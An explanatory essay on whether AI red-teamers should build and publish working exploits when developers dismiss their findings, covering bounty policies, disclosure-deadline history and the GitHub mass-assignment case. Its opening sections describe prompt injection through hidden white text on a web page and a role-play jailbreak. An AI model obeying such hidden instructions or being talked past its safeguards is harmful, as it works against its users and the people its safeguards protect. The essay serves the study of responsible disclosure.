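# Should AI red-teamers escalate to working exploits when developers dismiss their findings?

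## What red-teamers report and why developers turn it away

AI red-teamers attack AI systems to find and report flaws. Developers employ some of them, but many work outside the company. Some of these outsiders are academics or hobbyists, and others earn part of their living from bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. The developer may fix a reported flaw, known as a finding, or may dismiss it by closing the report, calling the flaw out of scope or intended, or never answering.

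A red-teamer who still believes in a dismissed finding can escalate, which means going beyond the first report with stronger proof, a wider audience or both. The strongest proof is a working exploit, a complete attack that has a real harmful effect, such as taking a user's data. Building an exploit, showing it to the developer and publishing it carry different risks, but people who argue about escalation often treat them as one act.

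### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and ordinary bugs

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and servers. Until December 2025 it had an ordinary coding error in the function that checks whether a site's name matches the name on its security certificate. If the name began with a dot, the function could report a match where the standard says there is none. An input that triggered the error did so every time. The maintainers corrected the function and added tests for exactly that case, and the same input then produced the right answer every time.

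In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message, and an AI system follows them against its user's interest. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a soup recipe, and the page's owner has added white text on a white background telling AI assistants to praise a certain brand of saucepan. The summary praises the saucepan, and the user doesn't know why. This can happen without any error in the code, because the model receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and models "cannot always separate data from instructions", as the security vendor Check Point Research (2026) puts it. A biased summary is a nuisance, but if the assistant can also open the user's mail and send messages, the same mechanism can leak private data.

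A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user whose chatbot won't be rude might get insults by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and its importance depends on the class. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, and any serious harm falls on people outside the conversation, whereas the victim of a prompt injection is the user. Developers rely on this difference when deciding which findings to accept.

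Both kinds of flaw are harder to confirm than the curl bug because outputs vary between runs. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, wrote in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that AI features create behaviours that "do not follow fixed paths". If an injection succeeds one time in five, an employee who tries it three times has about a 51% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, if the tries are independent) and may close the report in good faith. Yet an attacker who plants the text where a thousand assistants read it can expect about 200 successes. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of third-party prompt injection only if the behaviour reproduces at least 50% of the time. This rule spares its staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would succeed many times at scale.

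There may also be no complete fix. Retraining the model or filtering its inputs tends to lower an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero, and a filter strict enough to stop every variant may block legitimate requests.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for a finding, because many companies separate "security" (who can reach which data and systems) from "model safety" (what the model is willing to say or do). In March 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty to its existing security one. The new programme takes reports of prompt injection against users, and the old one takes reports of access beyond a user's permissions. Neither takes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for those that involve particular harms, such as biological risk. Google (2026) has moved AI flaws out of its programme for product abuse and into a dedicated one, with clearer rules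 on scope and reward. Before such changes, a red-teamer could easily send a real finding to a team that did not regard it as its job.

### The steps of escalation

A red-teamer can take several steps between emailing a developer privately and publishing attack code. Each step gives the developer more reason to believe the finding and changes who could be harmed.

1. Written description. The red-teamer explains what goes wrong and why it matters. The developer's staff pay in time, since they have to work out whether it is true. If they get it wrong, users stay exposed. The tester risks little.
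2. Minimal proof. A proof of concept is the least that shows a flaw is real, such as a harmless script or a recording. The tester now has to run the attack at least once, often on the company's live service, and so comes under its terms of use.
3. Complete exploit in the tester's own account. The tester plants dummy data in an account they own and steals it from themselves. No outsider loses anything. The tester may lose the account, and must also guard the exploit, which a thief could put to use.
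4. Exploit touching other people's systems. Reading a single stranger's record is enough to reach this stage. People who never agreed to the test bear the risk, and the tester may face prosecution or a lawsuit.
5. Public description. In coordinated disclosure the tester tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. In full disclosure the tester publishes every detail at once, whether or not a fix exists. A flaw that becomes known, or that attackers use, before the developer has a fix is a zero-day, and its users carry the risk.
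6. Published code. Anyone who can run a program can now run the attack. Users bear nearly all of the danger, though the tester may still face legal trouble.

As long as red-teamers test only inside their own accounts, developing a stronger proof mainly puts themselves at risk, while sharing the finding more widely puts users at risk. They can therefore develop a much stronger proof while telling only the developer, as happened in several of the best-handled cases.

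Publicly describing a flaw is also closer to publishing exploit code than it used to be. Rapid7 (2026), which sells security services, found that exploitation now follows disclosure within days. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, has noticed that whenever the project announces a flaw and its fix, people with AI models immediately search for similar mistakes nearby. He acknowledges on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that handling flaws in the open gives attackers a slightly longer window "at the expense of existing curl users".

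For jailbreaks, the last steps can become one, because the attack is a piece of text and a precise enough description of it is already the exploit. A red-teamer who wants to warn the public therefore has to decide how vague to be.

### What 264 vendors accept

Most developers that take reports publish rules for the people who send them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined those rules at 264 AI vendors. They started with lists of products in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, and merged each company's products into a single entry. For each company, they searched security.txt files, where websites say how to report a flaw, as well as the main bug bounty platforms and the wider web. They then checked the results against the company's own site. They found 168 documents. For the other 96 companies, they found no reporting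 channel, not even an email address.

The team divided each document by its headings into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal terms, and then looked for passages about AI. Only 48 vendors (18% of the sample) had any, which yielded 422 units of text to classify. To check consistency, two researchers separately classified the same 100 units. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect. The team also used archived web pages to trace 205 changes to the vendors' AI rules between 2018 and 2025.

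Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors proactive because these tell researchers how they treat AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29 list AI products or flaws in their ordinary policy, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI issues to an unpaid side channel such as a web form. Another 115 vendors are classed as silent, meaning they take reports but have written nothing about AI. The remaining 103 are classed as restrictive. Seven of these refuse AI reports outright, and the other 96 have no reporting channel, many of them perhaps because they are young firms that have not set up an inbox.

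A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix a reported AI flaw. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no AI wording in its policy but patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. The study covers companies' written policies, and staff may treat a given report more kindly or more harshly than the written policy does.

Where vendors do name particular flaws, their choices follow a pattern. The counts below are small, so they show a tendency and little more.

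| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying the model itself) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept findings framed by what an attacker gains, such as another customer's data. They are much less willing to accept findings named after a technique or consisting of bad output. The same prompt injection is therefore more likely to be accepted if the report shows whose files it reaches. Vendors also readily accept reports of model extraction, because they want to protect their own property.

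The vendors' explanations overlap. Eight said that excluded findings lacked demonstrable impact. Seven said that the reported attack was expected behaviour; the travel site Skyscanner wrote of "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five cited findings that nobody could reproduce reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said that no patch was possible. Google argued against jailbreak reports because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be infeasible to mitigate completely. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate its dedicated AI programme, also excluded issues the company already knew about and harms that people could already cause with other tools.

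Some of these reasons are better than others. If a chatbot repeats what any search engine returns, fixing it protects nobody. But the argument that the output affects only the user's own session fails whenever it helps that user hurt someone else. Developers have reason to withhold a bounty for a problem they cannot fix, but little reason to stop tracking it. Piao and colleagues similarly ask vendors to record content-safety reports and watch the trends, without asking them to pay for the reports. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation account for 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents in the study, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about them. The 41% may be inflated because news coverage shapes the incident database.

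The exceptions in these policies matter more to the question of escalation than the exclusions do. Among the nine most encouraging vendors, five will consider an otherwise excluded finding if the tester demonstrates harm, and four if the tester supplies a reproducible case or a strong proof of concept. The travel company Priceline will pay for AI issues that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way". Such rules give a dismissed red-teamer a reason to come back with a stronger attack, but legal protection for doing so is inconsistent. A safe harbor is a promise or a law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of their accounts, and some form of it appears in 67% of the policies that address AI, compared with 18% of those that do not. When a vendor's policy doesn't address AI, the tester usually has to guess what is in scope and what the company will tolerate.

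### The developers' side

Most reports that reach a security team are wrong, trivial or already known, and the people who close them are usually doing their job. The curl project has an unusually open record of this. By early July 2025, about 5% of that year's submissions were genuine vulnerabilities, according to daniel.haxx.se (2025). About 20% were "AI slop", plausible text that a language model had produced and nobody had checked. The remaining three-quarters or so were wrong but not obviously machine-made. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, reported that bans failed because people opened new accounts, and that public shaming worked only a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

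Then the reports improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop had not been a problem since March and that the confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16%, even though nearly every report now showed signs of AI help. He noted in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that about 43% of the year's reports had described real bugs with no security consequence, so roughly four in ten still described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Volume became the greater burden. By late May, when he published *The pressure* (2026), more than one report was arriving a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. curl refused all vulnerability reports in July. Since October 26 it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly.

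Using AI is no longer a sign of a bad report. In Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), researchers who report flaws to the company said they had used AI in 16% of cases in late November 2025 and in about 66% by the following spring.

Commercial platforms describe the same rise. HackerOne reported in April 2026 that submissions had grown 76% in a year and that about 25% proved exploitable, a share that had held steady. At Bugcrowd, queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks. Bugcrowd blamed novices with AI agents, bulk submission pipelines, and firms that sent in thin reports from several accounts to train their own systems on the reviewers' verdicts. Most of that surge was false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Both platforms sell report sorting as a service and have an interest in making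 the surge sound bad, but volunteer projects with nothing to sell report much the same problem.

Checking reports is slow, too. Security leaders surveyed by HackerOne (2026) estimated that validating a critical finding takes 30 hours on average, and the backlog of valid, unresolved reports on its platform grew 131% in two years. These figures cover all kinds of software. For AI flaws, HackerOne counted 540% more valid prompt injection reports in 2025 than in 2024, but that count doesn't show how many others its reviewers rejected.

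Developers have responded by setting stricter requirements for reports. In March 2026, Google began to demand better proof for some open-source reports, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On October 1 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty because the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, received over 30 reports in one month and now asks for a track record, though newcomers may still send a few. Filters like these also stop good reports. Researchers at the firm Bynario told the Financial Times that a new Apple bounty policy had held up their attempts to report dozens of flaws, including a macOS exploit worth $200,000, according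 to the headline of TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026).

The certificate bug in curl shows that a dismissal can survive a challenge. The maintainers fixed it but declined to give it a CVE, the public identifier for a known software vulnerability, because an attack needed a site name that the internet's naming system forbids and, in practice, an attacker already on the victim's machine. The reporter then escalated without putting any user in danger, by appealing to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and in June 2026 agreed with curl, as Stenberg recounts on daniel.haxx.se.

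By contrast, the maintainers accepted a September 2026 report from Luna Tong of Anthropic. It described a memory error that could let a malicious server run code on a victim's machine, and it included a complete environment for reproducing the problem. The maintainers confirmed the error within hours and moved their next release forward by two weeks, and the whole process took place in private. Stenberg's advice to reporters partly explains the speed. Somebody has to build a test that triggers the flaw, and if the reporter doesn't, the maintainers have to.

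### Kinds of dismissal

In the cases that follow, developers give a handful of reasons for dismissing red-teamers' findings, and a working exploit answers only some of them.

- No proven impact: the developer cannot reproduce the finding or sees no harm in it. A stronger proof answers this directly.
- Out of scope: the developer's rules exclude the product or the type of flaw. An exploit helps only if it reveals an effect that the rules do cover.
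- Intended behaviour: the system works as designed, or the attack lies outside the threat model, meaning the set of attacks that the developer undertakes to resist. The dispute is then about the design, and an exploit can show what the design costs users.
- Safety, not security: the developer sends the finding to another team or an unpaid form.
- Known, minor or unfixable: the developer accepts that the flaw exists and chooses to live with it.
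- Silence: there is no channel, or nobody replies.

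## How software security arrived at disclosure deadlines

Most of the rules AI red-teamers follow today grew out of a dispute over ordinary software. The dispute began when vendors had little reason to fix the flaws outsiders reported.

### Secrecy, Bugtraq and L0pht

In the early years of computer networks, researchers who found a flaw told the vendor privately. CERT, which opened in 1988 as a clearinghouse for these reports, verified each one, alerted the vendor and published the details only when a fix was available. Bruce Schneier (2001), a cryptographer who then ran a security company, wrote in his newsletter that vendors could therefore leave flaws unfixed without consequence. Many flaws stayed open for years, he wrote, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public or ran smear campaigns against them.

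Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, posting flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where vendors, administrators, journalists and attackers all read them at once. Vendors who had ignored private reports now hurried to patch, partly so that they could publicize their quick response in press releases.

Some vendors also defended themselves by denying that anyone could exploit the flaw. L0pht, a Boston hacker group formed in 1992, responded to one such denial by writing a working exploit. Its website quoted Microsoft as saying "That vulnerability is completely theoretical", and below this was the group's own slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992". *That Vulnerability is "Theoretical"!* (Jericho, 2017) reconstructs the story from members' recollections. The members agree that a Microsoft spokesperson's remark provoked the exploit and that the slogan dates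 from about 1995, but nobody could confirm which flaw was involved.

Mudge, one of the members, remembered several such exchanges. Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail, had told him in person that a certain version contained no buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Mudge published an exploit for a buffer overflow in that version and included Allman's assurance in the opening comments. Later, a Microsoft article in a trade magazine called the group's password cracker, L0phtCrack, a theoretical risk. Mudge decided it was crucial both to write proofs of concept and to release them.

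L0pht therefore treated building an exploit and publishing it as one step. A private demonstration might have convinced the vendor's engineers, but customers would still have been relying on the vendor's public denial.

### CERT/CC's 45 days

In 2000, CERT itself stopped waiting for vendors to patch flaws before publishing them. Shawn Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq's readers that from 9 October the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) would publish reported flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair meant changing a technical standard. The public would learn that a flaw existed and what it affected, but according to Government Technology, CERT/CC would still not publish exploits.

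CERT/CC still uses the 45-day deadline. The Q&A attached to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that large organisations already find this deadline tough and that a shorter one would not realistically help. CERT/CC publishes even without a fix because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have no choice but to publish on their own to coerce the vendor, and what they publish often includes a working exploit. A dependable deadline gives those researchers a responsible way to get their findings published.

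If a vendor refuses to act, a researcher can therefore take the finding to CERT/CC, which typically counts the 45 days before disclosure from its first attempt to contact the vendor, whether or not the vendor replies. A vendor that disputes the flaw can have its statement published alongside the finding. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists silence, bad faith and denial that the flaw exists as reasons to publish earlier than planned. It lists honest progress on a fix and severe danger to safety-critical systems as reasons to wait. If CERT/CC declines a report, it asks the researcher to make a good-faith effort to reach the vendor before going public.

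### Culp and Schneier on publishing exploits

In 2001 five computer worms, Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda, spread across the internet and did billions of dollars of damage. That October, Scott Culp's *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) blamed the security community for helping. Culp managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handled reports of flaws in Microsoft's products. He used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for an attack without regard to how people would use them.

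Culp pointed out that every one of the worms used a flaw for which somebody had published such instructions, and that their creators had copied the published techniques, sometimes down to the file names and exploit code. Relative novices could now build highly destructive software. He accepted that worms would still exist without published exploits, but he thought the community could at least "raise the bar".

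Culp then disputed the three benefits that publishers claimed for exploits: helping administrators protect their networks, frightening users into patching, and putting pressure on vendors. He argued that administrators need a patch or a workaround and can apply either without knowing how the attack works, much as people take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. As for frightening users, vendors had released patches for these flaws before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them. On pressure, Culp replied that a vendor's first duty is to its customers, and that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would have to find other ways to protect those customers.

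Culp wanted researchers to inform the vendor, work with it while it developed the patch, and then publish what the flaw affected and how users could protect themselves. He set no deadline, so a researcher whose vendor never started on a patch would wait forever. David LeBlanc, a Microsoft colleague who defended the essay, called a vendor who fixes bugs only when its customers face attack "a very different problem" in a passage preserved in the University of Fribourg's *information anarchy* archive. But this is exactly the problem a dismissed researcher faces. The worms are weak evidence about it, because in every case the vendor had already shipped the fix.

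Schneier answered in November with an argument about incentives. Users suffer when attackers exploit a flaw, but the vendor pays for the repair. Vendors were exempt from the product liability that applies to other industries, so they did not have to compensate users, and keeping a flaw quiet cost them less than fixing it. Publishing flaws changed that by threatening vendors with embarrassment and lost sales. Schneier credited publication with turning an industry that belittled flaws into one that fixed them quickly.

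Secrecy also protects users only if no attacker already knows about the flaw, and attackers had sometimes traded flaws for months or years before the vendor heard of them. Schneier pictured the danger as a curve over time. It rises when someone discovers the flaw, rises again as word spreads, jumps when someone writes an automatic exploit, and falls after the patch, though never to zero. He called the area under the curve the window of exposure. Both camps wanted to shrink it: advocates of secrecy hoped to keep the curve low, while advocates of publication hoped to bring it down sooner.

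Schneier also explained that describing a flaw may not be enough, because a vendor can deny a vague warning and call a detailed account theoretical if it comes without code. Intel had recently called a flaw in its video encryption theoretical after Niels Ferguson, who found it, withheld the details for fear of prosecution. Customers couldn't check for themselves and had to trust either Ferguson or Intel. Demonstration code settles whether a flaw is real and lets outsiders test whether the eventual patch works.

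Yet Schneier conceded a good deal to Culp. He thought distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible and possibly criminal, and he opposed publishing hard-to-repair flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control. His rule was to tell the vendor, promise to publish in a few weeks, and then do so. If the vendor refuses to act, the researcher publishes the details with demonstration code, but not a tool that an unskilled attacker could use. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because skilled people can turn a demonstration into a tool and share it for free. Schneier knew this, and said that publication does harm users but that its benefit is greater.

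Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Elias Levy (2001), who moderated Bugtraq, replied that the building "is on fire". The analogy partly supports both, because a warning is valuable when there is a fire, but people can still be hurt in the rush for the door.

### Project Zero's 90 days

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to publish the details of a flaw. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). In 2014, Google started Project Zero, a team to find flaws in widely used software. The team gave every vendor 90 days to release a patch. It published the details at the deadline if there was no patch, and sooner if there was one.

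The team enforced the 90-day rule strictly at first. It refused to delay disclosing one Microsoft flaw for two more days until the patch was ready, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*. In February 2015 Evans, Hawkes and colleagues announced a 14-day grace period for vendors who could name a release date, and extended the 90-day rule to the rest of Google's researchers.

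One side effect of the deadline was that vendors sometimes patched only the exact attack in the report and left close variants open. Tim Willis (2020) announced that the team would wait the full 90 days before publishing the details, even after an early fix, so that a vendor who patched quickly could use the remaining time to look for variants and get users to update. A year later, Willis (2021) acknowledged that patches were not arriving noticeably faster. The team then gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and, if they met that deadline, gave users a separate 30 days to install it before the details were published.

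In July 2025, the team began publicly naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without giving technical details (Willis, 2025). Willis wanted phone makers and others who build on the affected code to know that a fix was coming. CERT/CC's staff, by contrast, warn against teasing a flaw before publishing its details, because in their experience a skilled person who hears only that a feature has a flaw can find it.

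According to Project Zero's answers, last updated in July 2025, if a vendor calls a report invalid or says it will not issue a patch, the team publishes the technical details with the label "WontFix" and its own assessment of the vendor's response. The team reasons that a vendor who says something is not a security flaw has no grounds to ask for secrecy, since people discuss ordinary bugs openly. The team reports that vendors have assessed its findings more carefully as a result and that serious disagreements are rare, though an outsider with less standing may meet them more often. The rule also assumes that the vendor is merely mistaken about a flaw it could repair, so it would be a poor guide to a jailbreak that nobody can patch.

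Project Zero publishes proof-of-concept code. It has argued that this helps attackers little, because a typical report covers only one of the flaws that a real attack must chain together. Anyone able to supply the others could probably have found a substitute for that one. This argument depends on exploits being slow and expensive to write.

Ian McKellar, a reader commenting under Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), also questioned Google's motives. He objected that Google gains whenever it reduces confidence in a competitor's product, and so had to hold itself to the same standard. Its record is mixed, because Project Zero disclosed Google's delays but Google still missed deadlines. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six reports whose deadlines had passed without a fix, and five concerned Google's own Android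 and Pixel products.

### How vendors respond to publication

Economists have tested Schneier's claim that publication speeds up patches. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched public and non-public flaws. Disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors.

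The 137% is the increase, after publication, in the chance that a vendor who has not yet patched will do so at a given moment. The journal version of the study, *An empirical analysis of software vendors' Patch release behavior* (2010), expresses this as a rise of nearly two and a half times in the instantaneous probability of a patch. For example, if a vendor had an invented 2% chance of patching on any day while the flaw was private, publication would raise that to about 4.7%. The time by which half of such vendors have patched would fall from about 34 days to about 14, but the number who eventually patch might not change.

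The researchers could not decide at random which flaws became public, so an estimate of the effect of publication depends on how well the statistics adjust for the kind of flaw and how it was reported. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, used the team's records for 2001 to 2003 to plot the share of flaws still unpatched over time. The raw curves did not fit the popular belief that publication hurries vendors. One possible reason is that reporters keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first, which would make private reporting look fast. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because vendors had closer ties with CERT/CC or trusted its analysis.

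The data are also more than twenty years old and come from software that vendors could patch and ship. They measure how quickly vendors released patches, not how good the patches were or how much harm users suffered in the meantime. They are also not broken down by whether the vendor had already dismissed the finding. Vendors who had may respond to publication more strongly than average because they were doing nothing before, or less strongly because they have committed themselves to a position.

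Project Zero's figures suggest that a deadline can usually work without the team publishing an unpatched flaw. Of the 154 bugs fixed by February 2015, vendors had fixed 85% within 90 days, and the share was 95% for the 73 bugs both reported and fixed since October 2014. By July 2025, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws (4.5%) without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

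These before-and-after comparisons come from the team that set the deadline, and they cover a period when vendors were improving for other reasons too. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. In those cases, the deadline speeds up the fix for one flaw by delaying the fix for another, which may be more serious.

Publicity has also failed to produce prompt patches. In November 2008, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw it had known about since 2001 (The Register, 2008). Working exploit code was already public, and Metasploit, a widely used attack-testing toolkit, had included a test for the flaw since July 2007. Microsoft issued the patch only after successive versions of Windows had reduced the flaw's scope. A vendor may prefer years of bad press to a repair it finds too disruptive. Publishing an exploit early also does not reliably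 hurry the companies that use the software. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a vendor-run study of 473 exploited flaws, which found that exploits published before a patch gave criminals a head start without creating urgency.

### A worked example of exposure

Schneier's window of exposure can be turned into a small calculation. The numbers below are all invented and describe one serious flaw in a product whose vendor is in no hurry to fix it.

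- If the researcher keeps the flaw secret indefinitely, the vendor takes 300 days to patch it.
- If the researcher sets a 90-day deadline, there is an 80% chance that the vendor patches on day 80. Otherwise the researcher publishes on day 90.
- Whenever the researcher publishes an exploit, the vendor patches 20 days later.
- While the flaw is secret, there is a 0.1% chance each day that an attacker finds and uses it. Once the exploit is public, the daily chance is 5%.

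With a daily chance *h*, the chance of at least one attack in *n* days is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Over 300 days of secrecy, the risk is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Under the deadline, users face a 7.7% risk if the vendor patches on day 80. If the vendor misses the deadline, users are exposed for 90 days before disclosure and 20 days after it, and the risk is 67.2%. The average risk under the deadline is 0.8 × 7.7% + 0.2 × 67.2%, or about 20%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for attackers who find secret flaws ten times as easily.

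| Policy | Expected days until a patch | Chance of attack first, at 0.1% a day while secret | Chance of attack first, at 1% a day while secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 90-day deadline | 86 | 20% | 61% |
| Immediate publication | 20 | 64% | 64% |

At the lower rate, a researcher who minimized days of exposure would choose the option with the highest chance of attack. Immediate publication gives by far the fewest days, but each day with a public exploit is fifty times as dangerous as a day without one.

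The deadline is only slightly safer than secrecy, and its advantage depends on the vendor. If the chance of an on-time patch falls from 80% to below about 69%, secrecy becomes safer, because the researcher too often publishes an exploit for an unpatched flaw. Secrecy is also safer if the vendor, left alone, would patch within about 218 days. Culp's position is therefore reasonable when the vendor is slow but sincere, and Schneier's is reasonable when the vendor would otherwise wait for years.

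Immediate publication is safer than the 90-day deadline only when attackers have more than a 1.1% chance each day of finding and using the secret flaw, because waiting then does little to protect users. The result also depends on what the researcher publishes. If a description without code carried a daily risk of 1% instead of 5%, and prompted a patch just as quickly, immediate publication would lower the chance of attack to 18%, compared with 26% under secrecy and 11% under the deadline. Schneier objects that vendors may ignore a description, in which case the patch would not come within 20 days.

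A working exploit can also affect the result if the researcher only shows it privately to the vendor. Suppose this raises the chance of a patch on day 80 from 80% to 95%. Under the original assumptions, the risk with a deadline then falls from 20% to 11%, provided that nobody steals the exploit. The calculation doesn't work for a flaw that can't be patched, because the dangerous period after publication never ends.

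### Shorter deadlines in 2026

By late 2026, AI had changed the assumption about how easily attackers find secret flaws. Natalie Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that language models had made flaws quicker to find and exploit, and had made it more likely that several people, including attackers, would find the same one. Models can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the 30 days of silence after a fix no longer did much to protect users. Her team was finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

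Project Zero therefore dropped both the 30 days and the grace period. It now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not they have been fixed. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Exceptions remain for flaws that attackers are already using, details that others have made public, and vendors who ask for publication. A vendor's refusal to fix a flaw is not an exception, so under the new wording Project Zero publishes a dismissed finding on the same schedule as any other. The team will still track whether vendors have fixed a flaw, but it no longer has to settle that question before publishing.

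Three days later, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced a faster change for flaws that it finds in other people's software. From 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It gave the same main reason, that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards, and will try to supply a patch with each report.

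The worked example shows why a higher rate of rediscovery favours a shorter deadline. Suppose its deadline is cut from 90 days to 30, and vendors who meet the new deadline patch on day 25. If the daily risk while the flaw is secret is 0.1%, the shorter deadline is safer only if at least 73% of vendors meet it. If the daily risk is 1%, the shorter deadline is safer even if only 24% do.

Many vendors would have to speed up to meet a shorter deadline. Of the 57 reports that Project Zero listed as closed between January and early November 2026, 38 had taken more than 30 days, including 21 that had taken more than 60. Those times may exaggerate how hard it would be to speed up, because vendors with 90 days have little reason to finish in 30. But vendors told Project Zero that if they couldn't meet a deadline, they might give up on it, or fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones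 reported by people who had set no date. Silvanovich recommended shortening the deadline in stages because of these concerns and the danger of exposing unfixed flaws while vendors adapt.

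## GitHub, Facebook and OpenAI: proving a flaw on a live system

L0pht could test its exploits on its own computers, because the software it attacked ran there. A website or an AI assistant runs on the company's servers, and a tester who attacks it there may reach other people's accounts and data. Egor Homakov attacked a live system at GitHub in 2012, as did Khalil Shreateh at Facebook in 2013 and the security firm Hacktron at OpenAI in 2026. Homakov and Shreateh acted after their findings were dismissed. Hacktron had not faced a dismissal, but its team took more care than they did over what it touched once inside.

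### Homakov and the Rails default

Rails is a free framework for building websites. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, ran on Rails and also hosted the Rails project's code and public issue list.

When someone submits a web form, the browser sends the server a list of fields and values. Rails had a shortcut called mass assignment that copied the whole list into a database record. Rails accepted any field, including ones not on the form, unless a site's programmers had specified which fields users could change. Suppose a library's site lets members update their phone numbers, and the same record holds their unpaid fines. A member could set the debt to zero by adding a "fines" field to the form.

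Rails developers had known about this weakness for years. Nathan Willis (2012), in *GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate*, cites a 2008 article that found four of the five most popular Rails applications vulnerable. On 1 March 2012 Homakov opened an issue asking how Rails could force programmers to list the permitted fields. One developer accused him of trolling. The next day Homakov used the weakness on GitHub itself to file an issue dated to the year 3012, and apologised in the comments for what he called "naughty testing". Xavier Noria, a Rails developer, then closed the original issue, arguing that "the pros of the default configuration outweigh the pros of the alternative". He told Homakov that the project's developers already knew all this and that securing an application was its programmers' job.

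Some press reports blamed the wrong party for the dismissal. Silicon UK's *Disgruntled Member Hacks GitHub* reported that GitHub had ignored Homakov's warnings, but he had posted them to Rails, a separate project that used GitHub's site. It is less clear whether he also warned GitHub. GitHub's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012) credits him with privately reporting a flaw on 2 March, which the company fixed promptly. Another user, Max Bernstein, relayed Homakov's claim that he had emailed GitHub about the vulnerability and heard nothing. The two accounts may concern different flaws.

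At 8:49 a.m. Pacific time on 4 March, Homakov used the flaw to attach his own key, the credential that lets a user upload code, to the Rails project's account. He then added a file named "hacked" to the main copy of Rails. GitHub released a fix at 9:53, according to its *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation*. It also removed the key, suspended Homakov and began auditing all its code. GitHub saw from its logs that he had got into three accounts, the Rails project's and two that seemed to be proofs of concept. Later that day it found no malicious intent, restored his account, apologised for its unclear rules and published instructions for reporting flaws.

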